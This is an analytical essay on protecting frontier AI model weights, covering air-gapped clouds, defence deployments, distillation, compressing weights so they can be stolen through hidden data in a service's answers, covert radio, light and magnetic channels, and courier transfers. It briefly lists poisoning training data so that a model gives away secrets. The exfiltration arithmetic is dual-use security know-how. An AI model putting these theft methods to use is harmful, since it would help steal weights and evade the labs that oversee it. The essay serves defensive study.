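In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich argue that building security in from the start costs less than adding it later. They expect companies to spend too little anyway, because part of the damage from a theft falls on competitors and on national security. Isolation could therefore be worth its cost to the public even when it is too expensive for a company, which is a reason for governments to share the cost.

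### Microsoft's air-gapped clouds

Some customers already use large models behind air gaps. Microsoft runs separate clouds for the American government's Secret and Top Secret work, and on 15 January 2026 it added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to both, five weeks after OpenAI released the model to the public on 11 December. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026) recommends the model for planning, analysing long documents and modernising old software.

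The delay for GPT-4 was far longer than for GPT-5.2, though sources differ on its length. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) gives 18 months for the Top Secret cloud. The news site DefenseScoop reported a test copy there, apparently in May 2024, about 14 months after the public release, with accreditation for wider use coming only later. The two figures may refer to different stages.

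The air gap may not be the main cause of the remaining delay. Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for less sensitive official work, is not air-gapped, yet in April 2026 Microsoft's documentation still listed the older GPT-5.1 as new there. The page may have been out of date, but accreditation and commercial priorities seem to matter at least as much as the gap. In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three GPT-5.6 models for Azure Government without mentioning the classified clouds, so the five-week delay for GPT-5.2 may have been unusually short.

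The American Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, wants to make such speed normal. In a memorandum of 9 January, it ordered its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. GPT-5.2 took 35 days, though Microsoft must have begun the work before the memorandum was issued.

### What the armed forces actually use

A model can be available in an air-gapped cloud without the armed forces using it. In February 2026, a month after Microsoft's announcement, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* cited a Reuters report that Claude was the only chatbot from a leading AI company on classified military networks. It ran there through other companies' systems.

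The department has since widened its choice of suppliers. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* lists eight for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but gives no model versions or installation dates. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

A dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led the department to remove Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael is a party to the dispute, so his praise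 for the replacements deserves some caution. Still, the move shows that an organisation can replace the models on its classified networks within months.

One official told Vincent that work which took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, an unclassified service, so the difference doesn't show how much isolation slows work. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, no way to build agents and no access to email. An organisation can provide or withhold these functions whether or not it uses an air gap. The official's experience may also not have been typical, since the Department of War had already claimed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil.

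### Google's disconnected product

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025) announced the plan in April 2025, with NVIDIA's Blackwell systems as the hardware. Microsoft was slower to bring new chips into its classified clouds, announcing the older H200 there only in December (Microsoft, *Unlocking New Possibilities*, 2025).

TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described the planned version of Gemini as the first leading closed model that customers could run on their own premises. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that by August 2025 the air-gapped version was generally available, while the connected one was still in preview. At least in this case, customers did not wait longer for the isolated product.

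Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, describes the product as fully disconnected and says it runs on hardware that Google supplies. Customers can't install the software on machines they already own. In India, the telecoms company Airtel sells a version that its own staff manage on site. TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* lists translation, transcription, and document and video analysis among its uses.

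Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* noted that Google announced Gemini 3 for the air-gapped product in April 2026. This was about five months after the model's public release. By 23 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) already listed Gemini 4 Neon as a preview in one of its connected tools.

| Model | Isolated system | Date | Time after public release |
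|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | May 2024, for testing | About 14 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | January 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Gemini 3 | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | April 2026, announcement | About 5 months |

Google released version 1.0.7 of the software for its air-gapped appliance, a unit for use outside ordinary data centres, on 4 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.7 release notes* (2026). Neither those notes nor Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 explains how operators transfer updates to air-gapped systems.

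These products mainly protect the customer's secrets. The public can query the same models through connected data centres, and every isolated installation adds another copy of the weights to guard. The products are evidence that people can do useful work behind an air gap, but not that the gap makes the weights harder to steal.

### Why training is harder to isolate

A finished model is a fixed file that operators can bring into an isolated facility once and leave unchanged for months. A single copy may need only one server with eight GPUs. Training is harder to isolate. According to IAPS, developers of the most capable models use clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. During training, parts fail, engineers change the code, and new data keeps arriving. Developers may also want to train agents on live websites and outside software, which an air gap rules out.

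A security check slows work more when staff have to repeat it often. A one-day check on a model that the operator replaces every 90 days adds about 1 per cent to the cycle, but the same check adds 50 per cent to a two-day experiment. RAND's secure data centre avoids this problem because its software is fixed, but a laboratory still working out how to build its next model can't.

Training may also need more chips than one site can hold, and staff might then have to carry large amounts of data between sites on drives. There seems to be no public example of a frontier model trained behind a full air gap, so the success of classified clouds is only weak evidence that a laboratory could train one this way without falling behind its competitors.

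### Published models and copied answers

Even if a laboratory solves all of these problems and nobody ever steals its weights, other developers may publish a model of similar ability a few months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a shielded building that takes years to construct protects a lead of about four months.

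Four months can still be a long time in this field. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, training computation grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms contribute another factor of three. Together that makes a factor of 15 a year, or about 2.5 in four months. Software makers could also use the time to repair flaws before everyone has a model that can find them. The value of such a delay depends on how people use it.

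The measured lag also depends on which models Epoch can compare. The SL5 Standard is meant for laboratories that may withhold their best models, so their real lead could be longer than a comparison of released models suggests. Averages across many tests can also hide a larger lag in the few skills that worry governments most.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival benefit from a model even if its developer never publishes it. In 2026, Anthropic alleged that other firms had distilled Claude on a large scale. Anthropic competes with those firms, and its allegation alone doesn't establish how much they gained.

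An egress limit does little to prevent distillation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 2 gigabytes uncompressed, roughly 1/250 the size of the 4-bit model in the earlier examples, and they leave as part of the ordinary paid service. A full air gap would stop outsiders from querying the model, but it would also cut off customers, so a laboratory has to choose between preventing distillation and selling access to the model.

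Defenders reply that a distilled model usually falls short of its source. There is good reason to expect this, since the new model learns only from the source's answers to questions its developers thought to ask, and may imitate the style of those answers without acquiring the skill behind them. But its developers can also train it with other data and methods, and then the source's abilities no longer limit it. Comparing the finished models can't show how much each kind of training contributed, so the reply is much better supported for models trained only to imitate than for a well-funded rival's model, for which distillation was one step among many.

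### Ideas that people carry out

A rival may also learn how to build the next model. In their RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights can concern training, adjustments made after training, or ways to run a finished model more cheaply. The same insight can be in code, in a slide presentation and in a researcher's memory.

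They found 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. Those six are:

- questioning staff in seemingly casual conversation;
- learning from former employees;
- surveillance from outside the organisation;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away.

Twenty experts who took part in a May 2025 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the top threat. Some said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through a conversation at a party. The experts also rated several attacks as feasible for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured how often such leaks happen.

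An air gap around the weights does not prevent those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing knowledge into compartments, so that few people know a whole method. Their two highest levels of protection include isolated and shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such rules to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because the rules have to cover people and documents throughout the organisation. The objection about cost is stronger here, because a laboratory may struggle to produce new ideas if it guards its existing ones as strictly as its files.

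In the RAND report, however, the measures for protecting insights add to suitable protection for the weights rather than replace it, partly because a thief can learn some of a laboratory's methods from the model itself. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich likewise call weights unusually defensible because of their size. Brass Gershovich is a lead author of both reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

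To use a stolen idea, a thief also needs computing power, data and engineers, or has to sell the idea to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the training computation and budget. DeepSeek put the cost of computation for one final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's methods reduced the cost of training, but it still needed a large stock of machines.

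A laboratory can't count on its ideas going out of date before they leak. Some stay valuable for only a few weeks, but others help with every later generation of models. If a rival had learned early how to train models on human ratings of their answers, it could have improved every model it trained from then on, even without obtaining a finished one.

### The hardware for a stolen model

A thief needs few chips to run a single copy of a frontier model, so the argument defenders sometimes make, that a thief will lack the chips, is weak in that case. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can just hold the 525-gigabyte model from the earlier examples, and a server with eight has memory left over for the computation. IAPS says a state that steals weights can "easily" deploy them.

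A chip shortage matters more for a thief who wants thousands of copies. Ten thousand separate copies on eight chips each would take 80,000 chips. One copy can answer several requests at once, so many tasks could need far fewer, but a large service would still need a lot of hardware. A shortage may therefore keep a thief from automating research or serving a whole country, but it won't stop an intelligence service from using one copy to look for flaws in an enemy's software. For now this argument is based on arithmetic, since no public case shows a state running a stolen frontier model at scale.

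### Measurements that could settle the dispute

A laboratory that adopts isolation could publish how many experiments its teams complete, and how long each takes from proposal to result, before and after the change. Ideally, some teams would remain unisolated, with the same tools and number of chips, because improvements in AI assistants might otherwise hide a slowdown. If the isolated teams' output fell by only a few per cent, critics would have to drop much of their argument about research. If it fell by a third, advocates would have to show that the extra protection is worth the lost progress. A frontier training run completed on schedule behind a full air gap would be stronger evidence that isolation is workable than any number of chatbots running on classified networks.

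For services, a useful record would show the delay before each of several successive models reaches isolated users, and what each installation leaves out. The claim that isolated users must work with old models would be weaker if delays stayed near five weeks, and stronger if they returned to more than a year, as with GPT-4.

If open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few weeks, including in dangerous skills such as hacking, guarding closed weights would do little to delay the spread of those capabilities. A lag of a year or more would make the case for isolation much stronger. To measure the effect of distillation, researchers could train two copies of the same starting model with equal computation, with only one also learning from the closed model's answers, and then test both on unfamiliar tasks. If the copy trained on those answers came close to matching the closed model, the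 developer would have to worry about paying customers copying its model's abilities at least as much as about thieves stealing the weights.

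## How small a stolen model can be made, and what can leak without a cable

The value of an egress limit depends on how few bits a thief needs to steal. RAND's planning figure of 4 bits per parameter is for a model that still runs decently, but the stolen copy doesn't need to run when it leaves the building. A thief can compress the model until it no longer works, send it out, and repair it later on his own machines.

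### Repairing a model after the theft

Davis Brown and three colleagues tested this idea in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026). They compressed two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then restored the files to full size and trained the models a little further. They measured what survived with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

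| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

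The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. At about that size, the same model scored no better than guessing when compressed with AQLM, a leading method for models that have to stay fast. The extra training used to repair the compressed model took 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of what the developer had used for the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the training must have restored abilities that were still in the compressed file.

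MMLU scores don't capture all of the damage, though. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the actual next token about a third less probability than the original did, on a geometric average. Each MMLU answer is also a single letter, while an agent's work can take thousands of steps, and a mistake at one of them may spoil the rest.

The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it lost about half of its advantage over guessing and scored below the compressed small model, whose file is a sixth of the size, so a thief would have been better off stealing the small one. The comparison is a little unfair, because Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the small one. A longer repair might recover more, but they don't report trying one. At 3 bits their method did no better than AQLM.

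They claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure is slightly too high, since 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The evidence for the upper figure is much weaker. It comes from a model with 70 billion parameters that they compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be a 160-fold reduction. For that model they measured only the average numerical difference between the original and restored weights, and did not run full tests of what it could still do. A small average error can still do great harm if it falls on the weights that matter most. Among the models they tested on MMLU, the greatest reduction was 28-fold, and it lowered the MMLU score by 8 points.

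Within one family of models, the numerical error fell as size increased, so larger models may well be easier to compress, as Brown and colleagues suggest. A cautious laboratory should allow for that. For now, about 1.15 bits per parameter seems a reasonable planning figure, which would reduce the 2.1-terabyte model from the earlier examples to about 150 gigabytes. A 100-fold reduction is still conjecture.

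### From file size to the chance of success

Brown and colleagues also describe the theft with two formulas. They assume the thief already controls the server and can read the weights, but has to hide them in the answers the service sends to accounts he owns.

days needed = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the effect of compression. E is the amount of data each account receives in a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data in which the thief can hide something. p is the chance that the defenders notice the thief on a given day. The theft fails if they notice him before he has the whole file.

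The paper describes c as the "multiplicative reduction in model size", which a reader could take to mean 16 for a 16-fold compression. With that value, the first formula would imply that a compressed model takes 16 times as long to steal. The formula works only if c is the fraction of the original size that remains, which is 1/16 in this case. The paper's calculation uses 1/32, so the mistake is in the wording.

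They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, up to 200,000 accounts (0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users), and a usable share of up to a tenth. With the highest of these values, the formula gives the following times.

| What each account receives in a day | Full-size model | Reduced 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same and one picture | 118 days | 3.7 days |
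| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Readers should treat the right-hand column with some caution, because a 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per parameter, less than in any of the MMLU tests. The kind of output matters even more than compression. On these assumptions, a service that sends video to everyone would leak the uncompressed model within hours.

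A laboratory can work on each factor. Strict identity checks reduce N by making 200,000 false accounts hard to keep. Rinberg and colleagues recommend such checks alongside their method of recomputing answers. They also want every message leaving the server to match an incoming request, so that a program inside can't start a transfer by itself. Recomputation reduces s. Brown and colleagues assume the thief gets up to 5 bits per word, but the limit measured with recomputation is roughly 0.1. That would extend the 188 days for text to more than 20 years, if the result holds for models much larger than those tested.

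### The 194-day theft again

If a thief can use all of a capped line, the first formula reduces to the model's size divided by the line's rate. At 1 megabit a second, the 2.1-terabyte model takes 194 days to copy. Compressing it 16-fold cuts this to 12 days. If the defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the thief each day, his chance of finishing undetected is 14 per cent with the full file (0.99^194) and 89 per cent with the compressed one (0.99^12).

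The 14-fold reduction in the tests gives almost the same result: the theft takes 14 days and has an 87 per cent chance of success. A laboratory that had already followed RAND's advice and assumed 4 bits would have expected 49 days and a 61 per cent chance, so the study changes that laboratory's estimate less than the headline figures suggest. If the defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing the thief each day, even the 12-day theft succeeds only 28 per cent of the time.

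Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the second formula treats p as fixed, however much data the thief sends. This matters little when comparing a compressed theft with an uncompressed one at the same rate, but it overstates the chances of a thief who uses more accounts to go faster. Brown and colleagues also leave out the work of compressing the model, which the thief has to do on the victim's servers, where somebody may notice.

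To get the 194 days back, the laboratory would have to lower its cap 14-fold, to about 72 kilobits a second. The line could then serve about 86 users at 50 tokens a second instead of 1,200. But the laboratory can compress its answers too. Rinberg and colleagues argue for this partly because they think weights are generally harder to compress than text, though Brown's results make that less clear. If answers shrink to 18 per cent of their size, as real conversations did with a general model, the line serves roughly 480 users. If they shrink to 3.9 per cent, as mathematics solutions did after a brief rewrite, it serves about 2,200. Ordinary compression of the answers therefore doesn't make up for what a thief gains by compressing the weights, but rewriting the answers might.

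Compression also weakens a limit on the total amount of data that can leave. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a data centre that lets out only 10 gigabytes. That is enough for a model of 5 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter, or one of about 70 billion at 1.15 bits per parameter.

### Defences inside the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing a model's weights to make it harder to steal. One was to train the model so that its weights look more random and compress less well. After 100 million tokens of such training, the compressed file of a small model was 3 to 10 per cent larger for the same accuracy of the weights, though the measurements were noisy. That would add about a day at most in the 12-day example.

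Another defence was a version of the regular reordering described earlier, which is meant to keep stolen pieces from fitting together. Buck Shlegeris proposed this in 2023 and also saw that a thief could get round it by converting every piece to a common form. Brown and colleagues confirmed that this conversion works with little effort for a single layer of a small model. Converting all the layers at once was much harder, so a thief may still need considerable effort, but they conclude that the defence isn't sufficient alone. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate but lowered the MMLU score by 6 per cent, and they expect a skilled thief to filter the noise out.

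They prefer the forensic watermark, a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights that the owner can later read from a suspect copy. Their watermark holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where a particular copy was in use. A laboratory could then learn which server the copy leaked from and prove in court that the model was its own. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the whole message was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

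That evidence doesn't quite fit the theft they describe. The thief compresses the model drastically, then repairs it by training on 50 million to 1 billion tokens, about 40 to 800 times as many as the watermark was tested against. They don't report testing the watermark after compression or against a thief who tries to remove it. The owner also needs to get hold of the stolen weights to read the watermark. This may happen if a criminal sells the model or a company builds a product on it, but it is unlikely if a spy agency runs its copy in secret. Watermarks are easy enough to add that they are still worth using, but they don't delay a theft, so they can't replace a lower cap.

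### Signals that need no cable

An air-gapped model sends no answers to the outside, so the weights can't leave hidden in them. But every running computer gives off radio waves, light, sound, heat and magnetic fields. A malicious program can vary these to send data, and a nearby receiver can read the variations. Researchers have measured how much data such covert channels carry for more than two decades. They generally assume that the program is already on the isolated machine, though getting it there is a large part of the attacker's work. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023) also assume in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* that nothing interferes between sender and receiver.

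*A High-Speed, Long-Distance and Wall-Penetrating Covert Channel Based on EM Emanations* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2022) compares 20 earlier channels with the much faster one it introduces. The table gives the fastest channel of each kind from that comparison, except for magnetism, where *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han) has since reported a higher rate. The last two columns are simple divisions. The greatest distance and the highest rate may come from separate tests, so a thief could not necessarily achieve both at once.

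| Carrier | Highest rate | Greatest distance | 256-bit key | 2.1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 bits a second | 6 m | Under 1 millisecond | 650 days |
| Light | 4,000 bits a second | 20 m | 0.06 seconds | 130 years |
| Power line | 1,000 bits a second | Not given | 0.26 seconds | 530 years |
| Sound | 230 bits a second | 11 m | 1.1 seconds | 2,300 years |
| Magnetism | 133 bits a second | 0.35 m | 1.9 seconds | 4,000 years |
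| Heat | 0.03 bits a second | 0.5 m | 2.4 hours | 18 million years |

Real conditions usually lower these rates. The figure for light comes from *LED-it-GO* (2017), and reaching it requires a clear line of sight to a small lamp on the computer. According to Park and colleagues, it also requires a dedicated light sensor, and a smartphone camera receives only about 120 bits a second. In *MAGNETO* (2018), a phone received 5 bits a second without errors up to 3 centimetres from the computer, but at 5 centimetres a fifth of the bits were wrong.

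Errors greatly reduce how much data a channel can carry. *ODINI* (2018) gives its magnetic channel a theoretical capacity of 300 bits a second next to the machine and 30 at one and a half metres. Zhan and colleagues list the working channel at 40 bits a second, with 30 per cent of the bits wrong. If the errors are random, only about an eighth of that rate is usable, because the rest is needed to correct them.

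Most experts who spoke to RAND thought these channels far too slow for stealing a whole model, and calculations support this for nearly every channel in the literature. The new radio channel is a partial exception. It would take 650 days to send the full file, but only about 40 if the thief could first compress the model 16-fold. In tests it worked through walls up to 15 centimetres thick, with less than 1 per cent of the bits wrong. The thief would still need to keep a receiver within a few metres for six weeks, next to a hall full of other machines that give off similar signals. That sounds very difficult but no longer absurd, so a laboratory that relies on bare concrete shouldn't count on covert channels being too slow.

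### What shielding protects

Even a slow channel can leak an encryption key quickly. At 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key takes a quarter of a second to send, while the model takes five centuries. One radio channel in the comparison by Zhan and colleagues carried only 14 bits a second but reached 250 metres, perhaps beyond the site's fence. It could send the key in 18 seconds, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt them.

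New channels also keep appearing. *SmartAttack* (2025) describes one that sends ultrasound to a smartwatch more than 6 metres away at up to 50 bits a second. Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026), in *SPECTER*, found another in the way a computer controls the power of its USB devices. It carries between 0.2 and 1 bit a second, so sending a key would take 4 to 21 minutes, and they suggest it only for short secrets. It can also cause visible disturbances, such as a phone that keeps starting and stopping to charge. A laboratory can't list every such channel in advance, so it does better to keep phones, watches and cameras out altogether, as the SL5 Standard's rules for shielded rooms do. Park and colleagues say that many institutions still admit phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are off.

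Metal shielding stops the radio channels, including the fast one, but not slowly varying magnetic fields. Xiao and colleagues placed a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, and used a receiver in a nearby drawer to recover a private key and a short text without error. They did the same through 25 centimetres of concrete. With error correction the rate was 41 bits a second, at which the 256-byte key would take about 50 seconds to send. The tests used consumer graphics cards, and data-centre hardware may behave differently. Part of the signal lay below 1 kilohertz, the lowest frequency at which the SL5 draft requires its racks to be shielded.

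Distance protects against magnetic signals better than metal shielding does, because they fade within a metre or two. The same program's radio emissions were readable 14 metres away without shielding, so a laboratory needs both metal shielding and empty, guarded space around it.

A covert channel can only send what the malicious program can read. If the key to the weights stays inside a protected chip, as in the designs that tie a model to approved machines, a program elsewhere on the computer has nothing worth sending. Shielding then matters mainly as a second line of defence, in case someone breaks the chip's protection.

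Signals can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) examines how devices with no radio can be made to receive radio signals, and argues that existing plans for air gaps overlook this because they focus on outgoing data. An attacker could then send new commands through a wall to a program already on the machine. Commands are short, so a slow channel would be enough. A shielded room weakens incoming radio just as it weakens outgoing radio, but it does not block the routes by which capable attackers have reached isolated machines so far, which the same paper lists as altered hardware, compromised suppliers and portable media.

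## How models cross an air gap on storage media

Someone has to bring the first copy of a model into an isolated site, followed by updates, software patches and any new data. Unless the site has a one-way link for incoming data, all of this arrives on portable media such as drives, discs or tapes. Spies have long used the same media to get into isolated networks and to take data out of them.

### How much fits in a pocket

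The 2.1-terabyte model from the earlier examples fits on one 4-terabyte solid-state drive, at most about the size of a bar of soap. Copying it takes about 18 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. The 4-bit version, at 525 gigabytes, fits on a 1-terabyte memory card no bigger than a fingernail, but these cards write much more slowly. The table assumes a typical speed for each kind of medium.

| Medium | Assumed speed | 2.1 terabytes (16-bit) | 0.525 terabytes (4-bit) |
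|---|---|---|---|
| Fast portable solid-state drive, 4 terabytes | 2 gigabytes a second | 18 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Magnetic tape, 18 terabytes | 400 megabytes a second | 88 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Hard disk, 4 terabytes or more | 250 megabytes a second | 2 hours 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Memory card, 1 terabyte | 100 megabytes a second | Does not fit | 88 minutes |

Copying two terabytes is likely to take a little longer than eighteen minutes. Many portable drives first write to a small, fast area and slow down when it is full, so they can't keep up their advertised speed for the whole copy.

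Drives made for data centres hold far more. Solidigm released a solid-state drive of about 122 terabytes in early 2025, and later that year Kioxia and Sandisk each announced one of roughly 250 terabytes. A drive of that size can hold more than a hundred copies of the full model, and manufacturers may have made larger ones since.

If an employee copies the model to a drive and leaves the building an hour after starting, the average transfer rate is 4.7 gigabits a second. That is about 4,700 times the rate allowed by a 1-megabit cap, under which stealing the model by cable would take 194 days. Capping the cables without controlling the drives therefore protects a laboratory only against the slower route.

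### A lawful transfer, step by step

No single standard seems to cover the whole job of moving a model, but existing rules for sensitive data cover most of it. A careful transfer might go like this:

1. Two people approve the export. For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of them to be a custodian, meaning someone with the highest internal clearance. They want software to enforce the rule, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone.
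2. An export computer encrypts the weights with a new key, made for this one journey, and writes them to a registered drive. The key stays off the drive.
3. The computer calculates a checksum (the short fingerprint of a file) and signs it. The checksum reveals any change to the data, and the signature prevents a thief from swapping both the file and its checksum.
4. Staff seal the drive in a numbered case that shows whether anyone has opened it. A custody log records the serial numbers, and the name and time at every handover.
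5. Couriers carry the case. NIST's rule on media transport, which Mendix's *MP-05* reproduces, restricts this work to authorised people. The organisation must also document the journey and remain accountable for the drive outside its controlled areas.
6. The key travels separately, locked so that only a protected chip at the destination can open it. The sender releases it after the recipients confirm that the seal is intact.
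7. A separate station, with no connection to the isolated network, checks the signature and scans the drive.
8. Staff load the weights, check them against the original fingerprint and encrypt them again under the site's own key.
9. Both sites destroy the transfer key. Staff then erase or destroy the drive and record that they have done so.

A scanner can't look inside an encrypted file. The station can either decrypt the weights, which makes it one more machine with a readable copy, or check only that the drive holds one correctly signed file and nothing else. The second option seems better for a model from a known developer, but it relies heavily on the export computer, because malicious code that gets into the file before signing arrives with a valid signature. Some file formats for weights can also contain program code, so the receiving site should refuse those formats.

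Writing the model to the drive, reading it back, checking it on arrival and loading it take about 70 minutes in total at 2 gigabytes a second. Approvals and travel take up the rest of the day. An update that changes every weight is as large as the original model. A site that replaces its model every 90 days therefore repeats the whole procedure about four times a year, and it needs many more deliveries for security patches.

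### Erasing the drive

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index and leaves the data in place. Overwriting works well on a magnetic disk, but a solid-state drive has spare memory cells that an ordinary overwrite may miss.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current US guidance. It is the second revision of NIST's SP 800-88 and replaced the 2014 version on 26 September 2025. NIST defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. Clearing a drive protects against ordinary recovery software, while purging is meant to protect against a well-equipped laboratory. Destruction makes the drive itself unusable.

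Cryptographic erase, one method of wiping a drive, suits models especially well. If the drive has only ever held encrypted data, staff can destroy the key instead of overwriting terabytes. This also protects against a courier who secretly copied the drive in transit. He can't read the copy without the transfer key, and once both sites have destroyed the key, he can no longer steal it from either.

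The method fails if anyone kept a copy of the key. NIST (2025) therefore expanded its guidance on the method, with advice on which keys are suitable, how to wipe them and when an organisation may rely on keys it manages outside the drive. For nearly all other techniques, the revision now refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications or a standard the organisation has approved itself. A drive costs very little compared with a frontier model, so a cautious laboratory would destroy the key and then shred the drive.

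### The briefcases at Los Alamos

At least one leading closed model has been moved this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced that the company and Microsoft would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories were to share it. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3.

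Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado and that Venado was on a classified network. Its statement does not cover how the weights arrived, so Vox's account is the only source for the claim that they were carried in briefcases. Vox is an established outlet, and its reporter visited the site. The account is also plausible because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

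The order of events is less clear. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, described the supercomputer as about to move to a classified network. The August statement dates the move only to "earlier this year", while Vox puts it in August, after scientists had used the model for general research for a time. If Vox is right, the couriers delivered the weights to a less sensitive system, and the laboratory later moved the whole machine, including the model, to the classified network, so the briefcases never crossed that network's boundary.

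That move cut off several research projects that had been using Venado. According to Vox, this is one big reason the laboratory plans to add two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret science.

Vox does not mention encryption, keys or what became of the drives, so it is unclear how much the guards mattered. If OpenAI encrypted the weights and sent the key separately, a robber could not have read them, and the guards mainly prevented delay or a swap. Otherwise, only the guards and locks protected the model between California and New Mexico.

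### The SL5 rule and training at several sites

The SL5 draft requires anything too large for a Weight Enclave's egress limit to leave on encrypted media, with what Thiergart and colleagues call appropriate physical safeguards. At 1 megabit a second, only 10.8 gigabytes can leave by cable in a day, about half a per cent of the 2.1-terabyte model. Raising the cap would help a thief as much as the laboratory, because it applies to both their transfers. A drive can carry the same data, but people have to approve it, seal it and watch it leave.

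The rule is manageable for delivering a finished model, but it is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. In ordinary training, the machines exchange corrections to the weights after every step. With one 16-bit correction per weight, each exchange is 2.1 terabytes for this model. If a step takes 20 seconds, an invented but plausible figure, training requires 4,320 exchanges a day, while a daily courier allows only one.

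One full drive a day amounts to 194 megabits a second, which is a decent connection, but the wait between drives makes it hard for sites to train a model together. Each site would have to train alone for thousands of steps before combining its result with the others, and by then the copies may differ so much that averaging them undoes some of the progress.

The speculative daily exchange in the SL5 draft is meant for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which a site can keep producing for a while with slightly outdated weights. Waiting for the courier therefore slows it less than it would slow a site that trains on plain text, where every step depends directly on the last.

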